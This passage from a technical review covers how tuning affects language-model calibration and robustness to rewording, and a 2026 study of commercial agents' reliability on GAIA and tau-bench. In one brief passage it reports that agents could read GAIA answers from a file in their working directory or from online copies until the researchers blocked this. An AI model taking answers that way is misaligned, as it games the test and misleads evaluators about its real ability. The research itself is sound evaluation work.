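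This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues, who found that tuned models, including those in the Llama 2 family, were steadier. But sharpening a model's output probabilities can raise the score by itself. Suppose a model has two possible answers and gives the first 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. With unlimited samples, wording accounts for 4% of the variation. Halving the temperature changes the probabilities to 69% and 31% and raises the share due to wording to 15%, even though the model's top answer to each wording stays the same. The chat model's higher score may therefore mean only that its samples for a single wording varied less. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by running their models at temperature zero.

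More usefully, the table compares the AUROC from 12 samples of one wording with the AUROC from two samples of each of six wordings.

| Model and test | One wording | Six wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Base, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Chat, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Base, NaturalQuestions | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Chat, NaturalQuestions | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Spreading the same number of samples over six wordings closed about half of the gap between the chat and base models. This suggests that some of the chat model's confident mistakes depended on a particular wording, and that its answers disagreed once the wording varied. The chat model's sensitivity to wording and its poor confidence were thus partly the same problem. In a separate test on GPT-3.5, sampling over paraphrases improved AUROC without lowering accuracy, while raising the temperature improved AUROC but lowered accuracy somewhat.

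### Four preference methods on unfamiliar data

Unlike these studies, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compares many tuning methods on new kinds of data, but it doesn't measure calibration. Starting from one LLaMA-7B model after SFT, the team trained copies with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on the same mixture of general instructions and safety examples. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs of answers, and ORPO combines a preference loss with ordinary SFT.

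Llama 3.1 70B scored factuality by judging whether each answer was at least as accurate and complete as a reference answer. The generalisation gap is the score on familiar data minus the score on unfamiliar data, so a negative gap means the model did better on the unfamiliar data. The table also shows how often each model answered harmful requests it should have refused. All figures are for sampling at temperature 1.

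| Method | Factuality gap, Alpaca Eval | Factuality gap, multi-step instructions | Harmful requests answered, familiar | Harmful requests answered, BeaverTails (new) | Harmful requests answered, DataAdvisor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.5 points | −1.8 | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| PPO | 18.8 | 2.2 | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 10.3 | −8.5 | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| KTO | 12.8 | −6.1 | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
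| ORPO | 15.5 | −3.4 | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

The four methods differed much more on new harmful requests than on familiar ones. The ORPO model answered 8.5% of the familiar requests but almost half of the new ones in DataAdvisor, while the PPO and DPO models answered very few. The comparison with SFT is less fair because the SFT model had not been trained on the safety examples.

On factuality, no method was clearly the most robust. At temperature 1, DPO had the smallest gap on Alpaca Eval, a set of general instructions. At temperature 0.1, KTO had the smallest gap, at 12.5 points, compared with 14.1 for SFT and 14.6 for DPO. PPO had the largest gap at both temperatures. The judge's factuality ratings matched people's only 77.6% of the time, and they may have favoured DPO's longer answers because those seemed more complete.

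Janiak and colleagues reported the same experiments in a 2025 preprint and a 2026 version, so the two are not independent evidence. In the preprint's summary, they wrote that DPO and KTO "excel in factual accuracy", but in the 2026 version they limited the claim to factual robustness in the unfamiliar settings they tested.

Janiak and colleagues mention calibration only as a possible explanation for why raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 did not make the models less factual. They suggest that tuning had left the models poorly calibrated, with probabilities so concentrated that temperature made little difference. Concentrated probabilities would explain the result, but they did not compare those probabilities with accuracy, whereas Yaldiz and colleagues did so on new data for SFT and RLVR.

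## Models that are calibrated but brittle, and calibration that fails on new data

In most of the cases so far, tuning harmed calibration more clearly than stability under rewording. The reverse also happens. A model can score very well on calibration while relying on shortcuts, which are surface cues that predict the right label in its data without capturing the meaning. The keyword-following model in the worked example was built to do this, and real classifiers do it too.

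### Well-calibrated classifiers that rely on cues

In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) fine-tuned five models: BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ALBERT and BART. These models are older and much smaller than today's chatbots, and they only had to pick a label for each text. Four of the eight tasks were sorting news stories by topic (AG News), sorting questions by the kind of answer expected (TREC), judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and rating film reviews (SST-2). The other four used tweets.

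To detect shortcuts, the researchers first found the three words that influenced each prediction most. Their method, integrated gradients, fades the text in from a blank input and adds up how strongly the model's output responds to each word along the way. They then listed the words most closely tied to each label in the dataset, using a score called local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

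Here w is a word and y a label. The score is high for common words that appear with the label more often than chance would predict. A prediction counted as shortcut-cued if its most influential words were also in the top 5% by this score for the predicted label. The first factor increases with word frequency, so a very common word that appears slightly more often with one label can outrank a rare word that almost always appears with it, and even punctuation can count as a shortcut.

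The table shows the range across the five models.

| Task | Shortcut-cued predictions | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 92–97% | 0.01 |
| TREC | 85–97% | 0.02–0.39 |
| Tweets, sentiment | 73–85% | 0.02–0.09 |
| Tweets, emotion | 68–79% | 0.03–0.11 |
| CoLA | 51–67% | 0.11–0.22 |
| Tweets, irony | 72–86% | 0.14–0.35 |
| Tweets, hate speech | 92–95% | 0.36–0.48 |
| SST-2 | 84–89% | 0.44–0.47 |

On AG News, all five models had an almost perfect ECE, yet nearly all their predictions relied on words from the lists. In one mistake, the model chose "Business" instead of "World" for a Reuters story reporting that the United States wanted better relations with Venezuela after Hugo Chavez won a recall referendum. Bihani and Rayz attribute the mistake to words that usually go with another label, and the obvious candidate is "oil", since the story twice calls Venezuela oil-rich. Diplomatic stories that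 mention oil are rare enough in AG News that a rule linking "oil" to "Business" hardly affects the calibration score. If an oil crisis made such stories common, the rule would fail often, and nothing in it would make the model less confident.

Bihani and Rayz did not test the models on changed data, so this evidence is incomplete. Their method also counts legitimate cues as shortcuts, such as "awesome" in a film review, and they accept that "President" can be a genuine sign of world news. The 97% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of predictions that rest on unreliable rules.

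They also claim more broadly that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their results don't support this. Averaged over the eight tasks, RoBERTa had the lowest ECE (0.17) but the second-lowest share of shortcut-cued predictions (80%), while DeBERTa had the highest ECE (0.21) and the second-highest share (83%). On the hate speech task, shortcut use was heavy and calibration was very poor. The results do show that a low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model avoids shortcuts.

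The figures for SST-2 look doubtful. The paper's ratios imply that the models scored 90% to 95% on F1, a measure similar to accuracy. With two labels, confidence in the chosen label can't fall below 50%, so an ECE of 0.45 would require a model that is right nearly every time but has confidence barely above 50%. Fine-tuned classifiers rarely behave like that. The ECE calculation may have used the probability of one fixed label instead of the chosen one.

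Other researchers have run the missing test on similar models, but they did not measure ECE on the same predictions. *Learning Shortcuts* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) surveys this work. In one study, BERT scored three points below people on a language task, then fell to chance when the researchers removed cues such as the word "not". In another, removing shortcuts lowered BERT's performance on inference and fact-checking by 40% to 60%. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that larger, current language models also rely on shortcuts, in this case links between sentence structure and subject area.

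Good calibration on familiar data can even require a shortcut. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) studies the detection of collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, so the drain predicts the label. A model calibrated both for patients with drains and for those without has to use the drain to give the two groups different starting probabilities. The paper describes the resulting fault as overconfidence in one group and underconfidence in the other, which can cancel out in an average, as in the earlier two-hospital example.

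### Training models to predict their own accuracy

A good calibration score can depend on the data, but a model might be able to learn to judge its own knowledge in a more general way. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on each multiple-choice question before answering it. They defined accuracy as the probability the model would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without written reasoning. The test questions came from categories left out of training.

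Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. Some of this gain may come from a change in method, since the researchers read the trained prediction from the model's internal state rather than its words.

They then checked what the trained confidence was following. Besides accuracy, they calculated how concentrated the model's answers were, which they call output consistency. For M options with probabilities pᵢ,

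consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 if it puts all of it on one option, whether or not that option is correct. The table shows how closely Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence followed each quantity.

| Trained and tested on | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
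| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The difference seems to depend on how close the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test consisted of multiplication by one-digit numbers, and training had included harder multiplication as well as addition and subtraction with one-digit numbers. The medical test covered separate fields, such as ophthalmology. The arithmetic-trained models' confidence also followed consistency when they were tested on science and medicine. Across individual questions, confidence tended to be closer to consistency when the question was farther from the training data. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains only about a quarter of the variation.

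Following consistency works when a model is unsure and spreads its probability over several options, but it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right, but its accuracy on the question is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. This failure appears in the medical results, where Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence never fell below 25%, the level of chance, although the model gave the right option a far lower probability on many questions. Sharpening adds to the problem. Halving the temperature of the four-option model in the worked example raises its consistency from 0.21 to 0.61 without making its favourite answer right any more often.

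Yax and colleagues argue that a model's false beliefs may be as firm as its true ones, in which case nothing inside the model distinguishes them. In their experiments, confidence began to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to new subjects. Confidence began to track accuracy only later, and only on questions similar to those in training, as if the models had learned from graded answers which topics they did badly on.

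Consistent mistakes are not rare. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and sampled three more answers to each. In 6 of the 17 errors, all the samples supported the wrong answer. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that shortcuts learned from misleading associations in training data cause consistent, confident mistakes that standard detection methods miss, and that larger models make them too.

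Calibration training can still help on new subjects. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning improved both calibration and discrimination in an evaluation that included unfamiliar medical and legal questions. Consistency is still a fair guide to accuracy when a model knows a subject well. Yax and colleagues measured correlations rather than ECE, used small models and tested only multiple-choice questions, so it isn't clear how far their result extends to models that reason before answering.

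### When the answer stays the same but the confidence changes

Most robustness tests check whether a model's answer changes, but its confidence can change even when the answer stays the same. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked the model for its confidence again, using equivalent prompts. The stated confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. If a developer accepted only answers with at least 0.8 confidence, 4% to 9% of the decisions to accept or reject an answer would have changed.

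In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) found much smaller shifts in 11 models. They kept the question fixed and varied the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Among answers with the same meaning, the standard deviation of stated confidence was only 0.01 to 0.02 on two of their question sets, SciQ and PopQA.

This steadiness is less impressive than it sounds, because the confidence also barely changed when the model gave an answer with a different meaning. On PopQA, stated confidence was steady but badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.61. Xia and colleagues also simulated a confidence score that depends only on how hard the question is. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, so the usual metrics would not show that it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence.

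The way a model is asked for its confidence may matter more than the wording of the task. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence measured by asking in two different ways had a correlation of only 0.13. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models' stated confidence in the same partial reasoning also changed with the rest of the prompt.

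A model's stated confidence in an answer can depend on how the answer is written. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five open models answers to trivia questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. Confidence rose by 0.11 when one correct form of an answer was replaced with another, usually one closer to how the models would write it. That increase was larger than the 0.06 difference in confidence between correct and plausible wrong answers in the wider experiment.

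Token probabilities depend even more on the prompt. Kim and Kang took answers the models had already given and measured the probability the models assigned to them after different prompts. The average was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answers, and the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. No single temperature could correct for this, because the prompt changed the ranking of the answers as well as the scale of their probabilities. A threshold that a developer sets under one prompt may therefore be meaningless under another.

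Deliberate changes to the input can do more damage than ordinary variation. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) made changes meant to preserve the meaning. These lowered average stated confidence by up to 30% and often changed the answers too. Most of the defences they tested did not help.

### What a calibration score says about new questions

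Calibration scores on familiar data show how literally users can take a model's confidence when questions come from the same source, while scores on shifted data show how misleading that confidence can become when the source changes. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) measured both for the same trained models. In its method, the model states its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The reward compares the first number with the model's success rate over several attempts, and the second with whether that answer is right.

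Every model was trained on mathematics problems, then tested on new problems of the same kind and on three other datasets: GPQA (difficult science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. CoCA-lite is a simpler method in which the model states its confidence only before reasoning. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model | Mathematics (familiar) | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
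| 7B, RLVR | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| 7B, RLCR | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30B, CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |
| 30B, CoCA-lite | 0.023 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.756 |

Calibration training also improved calibration on the new data, but the 7B CALIBER model's ECE was still about three times as high on GPQA and TriviaQA as on mathematics, and ten times as high on SimpleQA. The mathematics scores are also slightly too favorable, because the researchers used the same questions to choose which checkpoint to report. SimpleQA is an extreme case, since all these models get only about 5% of it right.

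The two 30B models in the table look equally well calibrated on mathematics, but CoCA-lite's confidence there barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.51). The model seems to have stated roughly 80% confidence whatever the question, since its ECE and accuracy add up to about 0.80 on each of the three new sets. That confidence was close to its 83% accuracy on mathematics, so it looked well calibrated there, but on SimpleQA only about 5% of its answers were right.

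The method that is best calibrated on familiar data may not be the best on new data. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one method had a low ECE when the calibration and test questions came from the same source, but did worse than uncorrected token probabilities when they came from different mathematics datasets. Methods built for unfamiliar data can narrow the gap, as CALM did for Jin and colleagues, but to measure the remaining error on a particular new source, a developer needs right-or-wrong labels for a sample of its questions.

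Frontier models have the same weakness on unusual tasks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could identify the answer written by a teenager. Stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.12 with accuracy for Claude Fable 5. The correlation was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, so these models were more confident when they were wrong. Sending only their least confident answers to a human checker would have caught fewer errors than sending answers chosen at random.

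## AI agents in 2026: calibration improved while sensitivity to rewording persisted

Most of the tuning experiments used small open models that answered one question at a time. Rabanser and colleagues (ICML 2026) scored calibration and robustness for commercial models working as agents on multi-step tasks. Their study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

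### Tasks, runs and disturbances

The agents worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions, each with one short correct answer, that call for web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer and passes if the booking database ends up in the right state. The researchers used only the 26 of 50 τ-bench tasks in which an outside audit had found no errors.

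According to the paper, each agent did each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then repeated the tasks with one of three disturbances:

- **Rewording.** GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- **Faults.** Tool calls had a 20% chance of triggering a simulated timeout, server error or similar failure.
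- **Environment changes.** Data fields had new names, and dates and times had new formats.

After finishing a task, the agent saw its whole conversation again and rated its confidence that it had succeeded from 0 to 100.

Rabanser and colleagues score four properties separately. Consistency covers whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and cost similar amounts. If a share p of the runs succeed, the score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², so four successes in five runs give only 0.36. Robustness averages the accuracy ratios for the three disturbances. Predictability covers calibration, discrimination and the Brier score. Safety measures how often and how badly an agent breaks rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity. The overall reliability score leaves out safety so that averaging can't hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of releases, the overall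 score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy climbed steadily on both.

The next table gives GAIA scores for nine of the agents, from oldest to newest, taken from the project's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Calibration is 1 minus ECE, and prompt robustness is the accuracy ratio for rewording, so higher is better in every column.

| Agent on GAIA | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination | Prompt robustness |
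|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.5% | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.3% | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.88 |

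The two Claude Opus models are matched to their scores partly by inference, based on the paper's remarks that Opus 4.5 was especially well calibrated on GAIA and that Opus 4.7 was the only consistently underconfident model. Their τ-bench scores below are approximate because they are derived from averages over the two benchmarks.

| Agent on τ-bench | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination | Prompt robustness |
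|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.92 |

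The τ-bench figures are much less certain than the GAIA figures because they come from so few tasks. They also fit three runs per task better than the five stated in the paper. For example, GPT-5.5's accuracy on Princeton's dashboard is exactly 62 successes in 78 runs.

### How much of the calibration gain is due to accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and calibration scores did rise. But an agent that always states 100% confidence has a calibration score equal to its accuracy, so its score rises whenever it becomes more accurate.

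Google's agents come close to this on τ-bench. In Princeton's results, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a calibration score of 0.60 and an accuracy of 59.0%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash had 0.81 and 80.8%. Accuracy rose, but confidence seems to have stayed the same.

The other agents' average confidence can be estimated in a similar way. If an agent is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Rabanser and colleagues describe all the agents as severely overconfident on τ-bench, so this sum should be roughly right for that benchmark. It is about 88% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5's accuracy is 19 points higher. All nine agents in the table have estimates between about 88% and 100%, including Claude 3 Haiku, which failed four times out of five.

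The researchers suggest that post-training has become better at reducing overconfidence. On τ-bench, however, it looks more as if confidence hardly changed and success rates rose to match it.

The GAIA results are better evidence of progress. GPT-5.2 answered only a third of the questions correctly, but its ECE implies that its average confidence was at most 52%. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence must have been within about three points of its accuracy. Opus 4.7 was underconfident instead. If it was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 49%, compared with an accuracy of 73%.

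### Better averages, but few warnings about particular tasks

Discrimination did not improve on GAIA. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest accuracy of all 15 agents but the lowest discrimination, 0.57, so its stated confidence would be little help to a user deciding which answers to check by hand. Opus 4.7 also had lower discrimination than Opus 4.5. Rabanser and colleagues describe a general pattern in which models get better at estimating their overall success rate but not at predicting which tasks they will fail.

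Part of the decline may come from the scoring, which counts ties as zero. Another possible cause is that a strong agent's remaining mistakes are harder for it to notice because they look like successes. Weak agents often fail in ways they can notice, such as never finding the right web page.

On τ-bench, discrimination generally improved from a low level, possibly because the simulated customer's reactions give the agent clues about whether it has succeeded. The researchers found that, for most agents, skipping the tasks they were least sure of would improve accuracy no more than skipping tasks at random. They name the two Opus models as the only exceptions, though GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher discrimination score. GPT-5.5 had only 16 failed runs, so such small differences mean little.

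### Rewording still lowers accuracy

On GAIA, rewording lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 76.2% to about 66%, and GPT-5.5's from 62.8% to about 57%. Each developer's newest models in the table were more robust to rewording than its earlier ones. The researchers call the improvement across all 15 agents modest. One reason is that some less accurate agents were also robust. In Princeton's GAIA results, the only agent with a perfect prompt robustness score had an accuracy of 34.4%.

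On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku had the worst calibration of the nine agents, 0.33, but a perfect score for prompt robustness. An agent that fails most tasks in their original wording has little accuracy to lose when the tasks are reworded.

Calibration and prompt robustness moved in opposite directions from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7. On GAIA, calibration fell from 0.97 to 0.76 while prompt robustness rose from 0.77 to 0.96. On τ-bench, calibration rose and prompt robustness fell, though the fall in robustness amounts to only one or two tasks and could be chance.

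Prompt robustness also varied more across agents than robustness to environment changes or faults. On GAIA, prompt robustness ranged from 0.66 to 1.00 across the 15 agents. Every agent scored at least 0.91 for environment changes, and all but GPT-5.2 (0.62) scored at least 0.95 for faults.

This comparison helps to rule out chance. Agents vary from run to run even at temperature zero, and the accuracy ratio is capped at 1, so lucky runs can't offset unlucky ones. An agent that rewording doesn't affect at all would therefore score slightly below 1 on average. Chance lowers the fault and environment scores in the same way, yet those mostly stayed close to 1. Averaging all three into one robustness score hides this difference. Opus 4.5, for example, scored 0.91 for robustness on GAIA despite losing almost a quarter of its accuracy to rewording.

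Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but not with casual phrasing. The fault test was mild, however. In the published pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls in which a fault reaches the agent is therefore

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

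or about 2%. An agent that makes 20 calls would see no fault at all about two times in three. The researchers themselves say that their disturbances cover only a small part of what agents meet in practice.

GPT-4o wrote all the paraphrases in the rewording test, so the results may reflect how that model imitates people's typing. An automatic filter removed formatting debris and very short texts, but the protocol did not include a human check that the meaning stayed the same.

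In one of the paper's own examples, the rewording changes the task. The original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and asks about Paris, which leaves the agent less to work out. Other paraphrases may have made tasks harder, for instance by making the instructions on answer format less clear. Format matters on GAIA because the grading requires an almost exact match.

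Minor edits to the wording seem to do little harm. The environment test on GAIA also changed capitalization and date formats in the questions or added "please" and "thank you", and agents lost little accuracy. The larger losses probably come from more thorough rewriting. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that on open-ended tasks a new phrasing can lead an agent to run a different web search, and that the effects build up over later steps.

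### Faulty test items affect calibration more than robustness

Princeton lists wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions as faults in the 24 τ-bench tasks that the researchers left out. Rabanser and colleagues found that removing these tasks improved predictability for almost every agent, and that calibration improved most. Robustness and consistency did not improve reliably.

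Wrong answer keys make an agent look more overconfident than it is. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of the 26 sound tasks and always states 90% confidence, so its ECE is 0.10. If the other 24 tasks have wrong keys and all count as failures, its measured accuracy over the 50 tasks drops to 41.6% and its ECE rises to 0.48.

The accuracy ratio is unaffected in this example because tasks that count as failures under every wording lower both accuracies by the same proportion. If rewording lowers the agent's accuracy on the sound tasks from 80% to 72%, the ratio is 0.90. Over all 50 tasks, accuracy falls from 41.6% to 37.4%, and the ratio is still 0.90.

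Ambiguous tasks are different because rewording them may change how the agent interprets them. Removing them can therefore raise or lower the ratio, depending on which interpretation the grader accepts.

The size of the effect varies between real agents. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, which Princeton tested in an earlier round, had a calibration score of 0.68 on all 50 tasks and 0.81 on the 26 sound ones. Its prompt robustness rose less, from 0.84 to 0.89. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, calibration rose from 0.56 to 0.77, but prompt robustness fell from 0.92 to 0.79. The two sets of Gemini scores come from different rounds of runs, so the faulty tasks may not explain all of the change.

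Errors of this kind could lower calibration scores on any benchmark, so a low score may mean that the agent is overconfident, that the answer key is wrong, or both. Leaked answers, by contrast, make agents look more capable than they are. While preparing the final version, the researchers found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file in their working directory or from copies online. The researchers blocked access to both, so the GAIA scores in the early preprint are not directly comparable with the final ones.

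### What the study can't say about tuning

The study tested 15 finished models, but no base models and no versions of a model from before and after a training stage. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 may differ in size, data and pre-training as well as in preference tuning, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one stage.

The confidence scores were also stated by the agents themselves, whereas the GPT-4 plots used token probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues chose stated confidence because it is what ordinary users of commercial models can obtain. But the agents could see that the work they were judging was their own, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found tends to raise stated confidence. Some of the overconfidence on τ-bench may come from this way of asking.

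Each benchmark also used only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop. A different scaffold might change both scores by detecting more errors or giving the model better evidence of whether it succeeded.

### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that measuring reliability separately is unnecessary, because models that are capable enough will also be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always states 100% confidence.

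They accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are far from it and that benchmark developers keep making harder tasks. Below perfect accuracy, one agent may always fail on the same identifiable tasks, which a company can send to a person instead, while an equally accurate agent may fail on different tasks each time.

The τ-bench results support this reply. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had accuracies between 79% and 83%, but their discrimination ranged from 0.52 to 0.72. Zhou and colleagues had also found that more capable models could be less prudent. The objection is still partly right about calibration, since much of the gain on τ-bench seems to have come from higher accuracy alone.

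### What developers publish

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration score in nine model reports, including six on open models: DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. They present their September 2026 review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The review covers models released up to May 2026, so it can't show whether developers have changed their practice since. It also did not check whether the reports measure robustness to rewording.

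Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that calibration goes unreported more because of convention than difficulty. They want every benchmark result to include a calibration score, leaderboards to add a column for it, and peer reviewers to treat a missing score as they would missing training details. Reporting calibration would be easy for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code, where each answer is right or wrong. For open-ended writing, researchers still disagree about what should count as the model's confidence and as a correct answer.

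Outside researchers can measure the calibration of released models. The Princeton study did this for two of the nine models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with no help from the companies except computing credits from OpenAI and Google. But outsiders can't test the unreleased base versions, so only the developers could publish a before-and-after comparison like the one for GPT-4.
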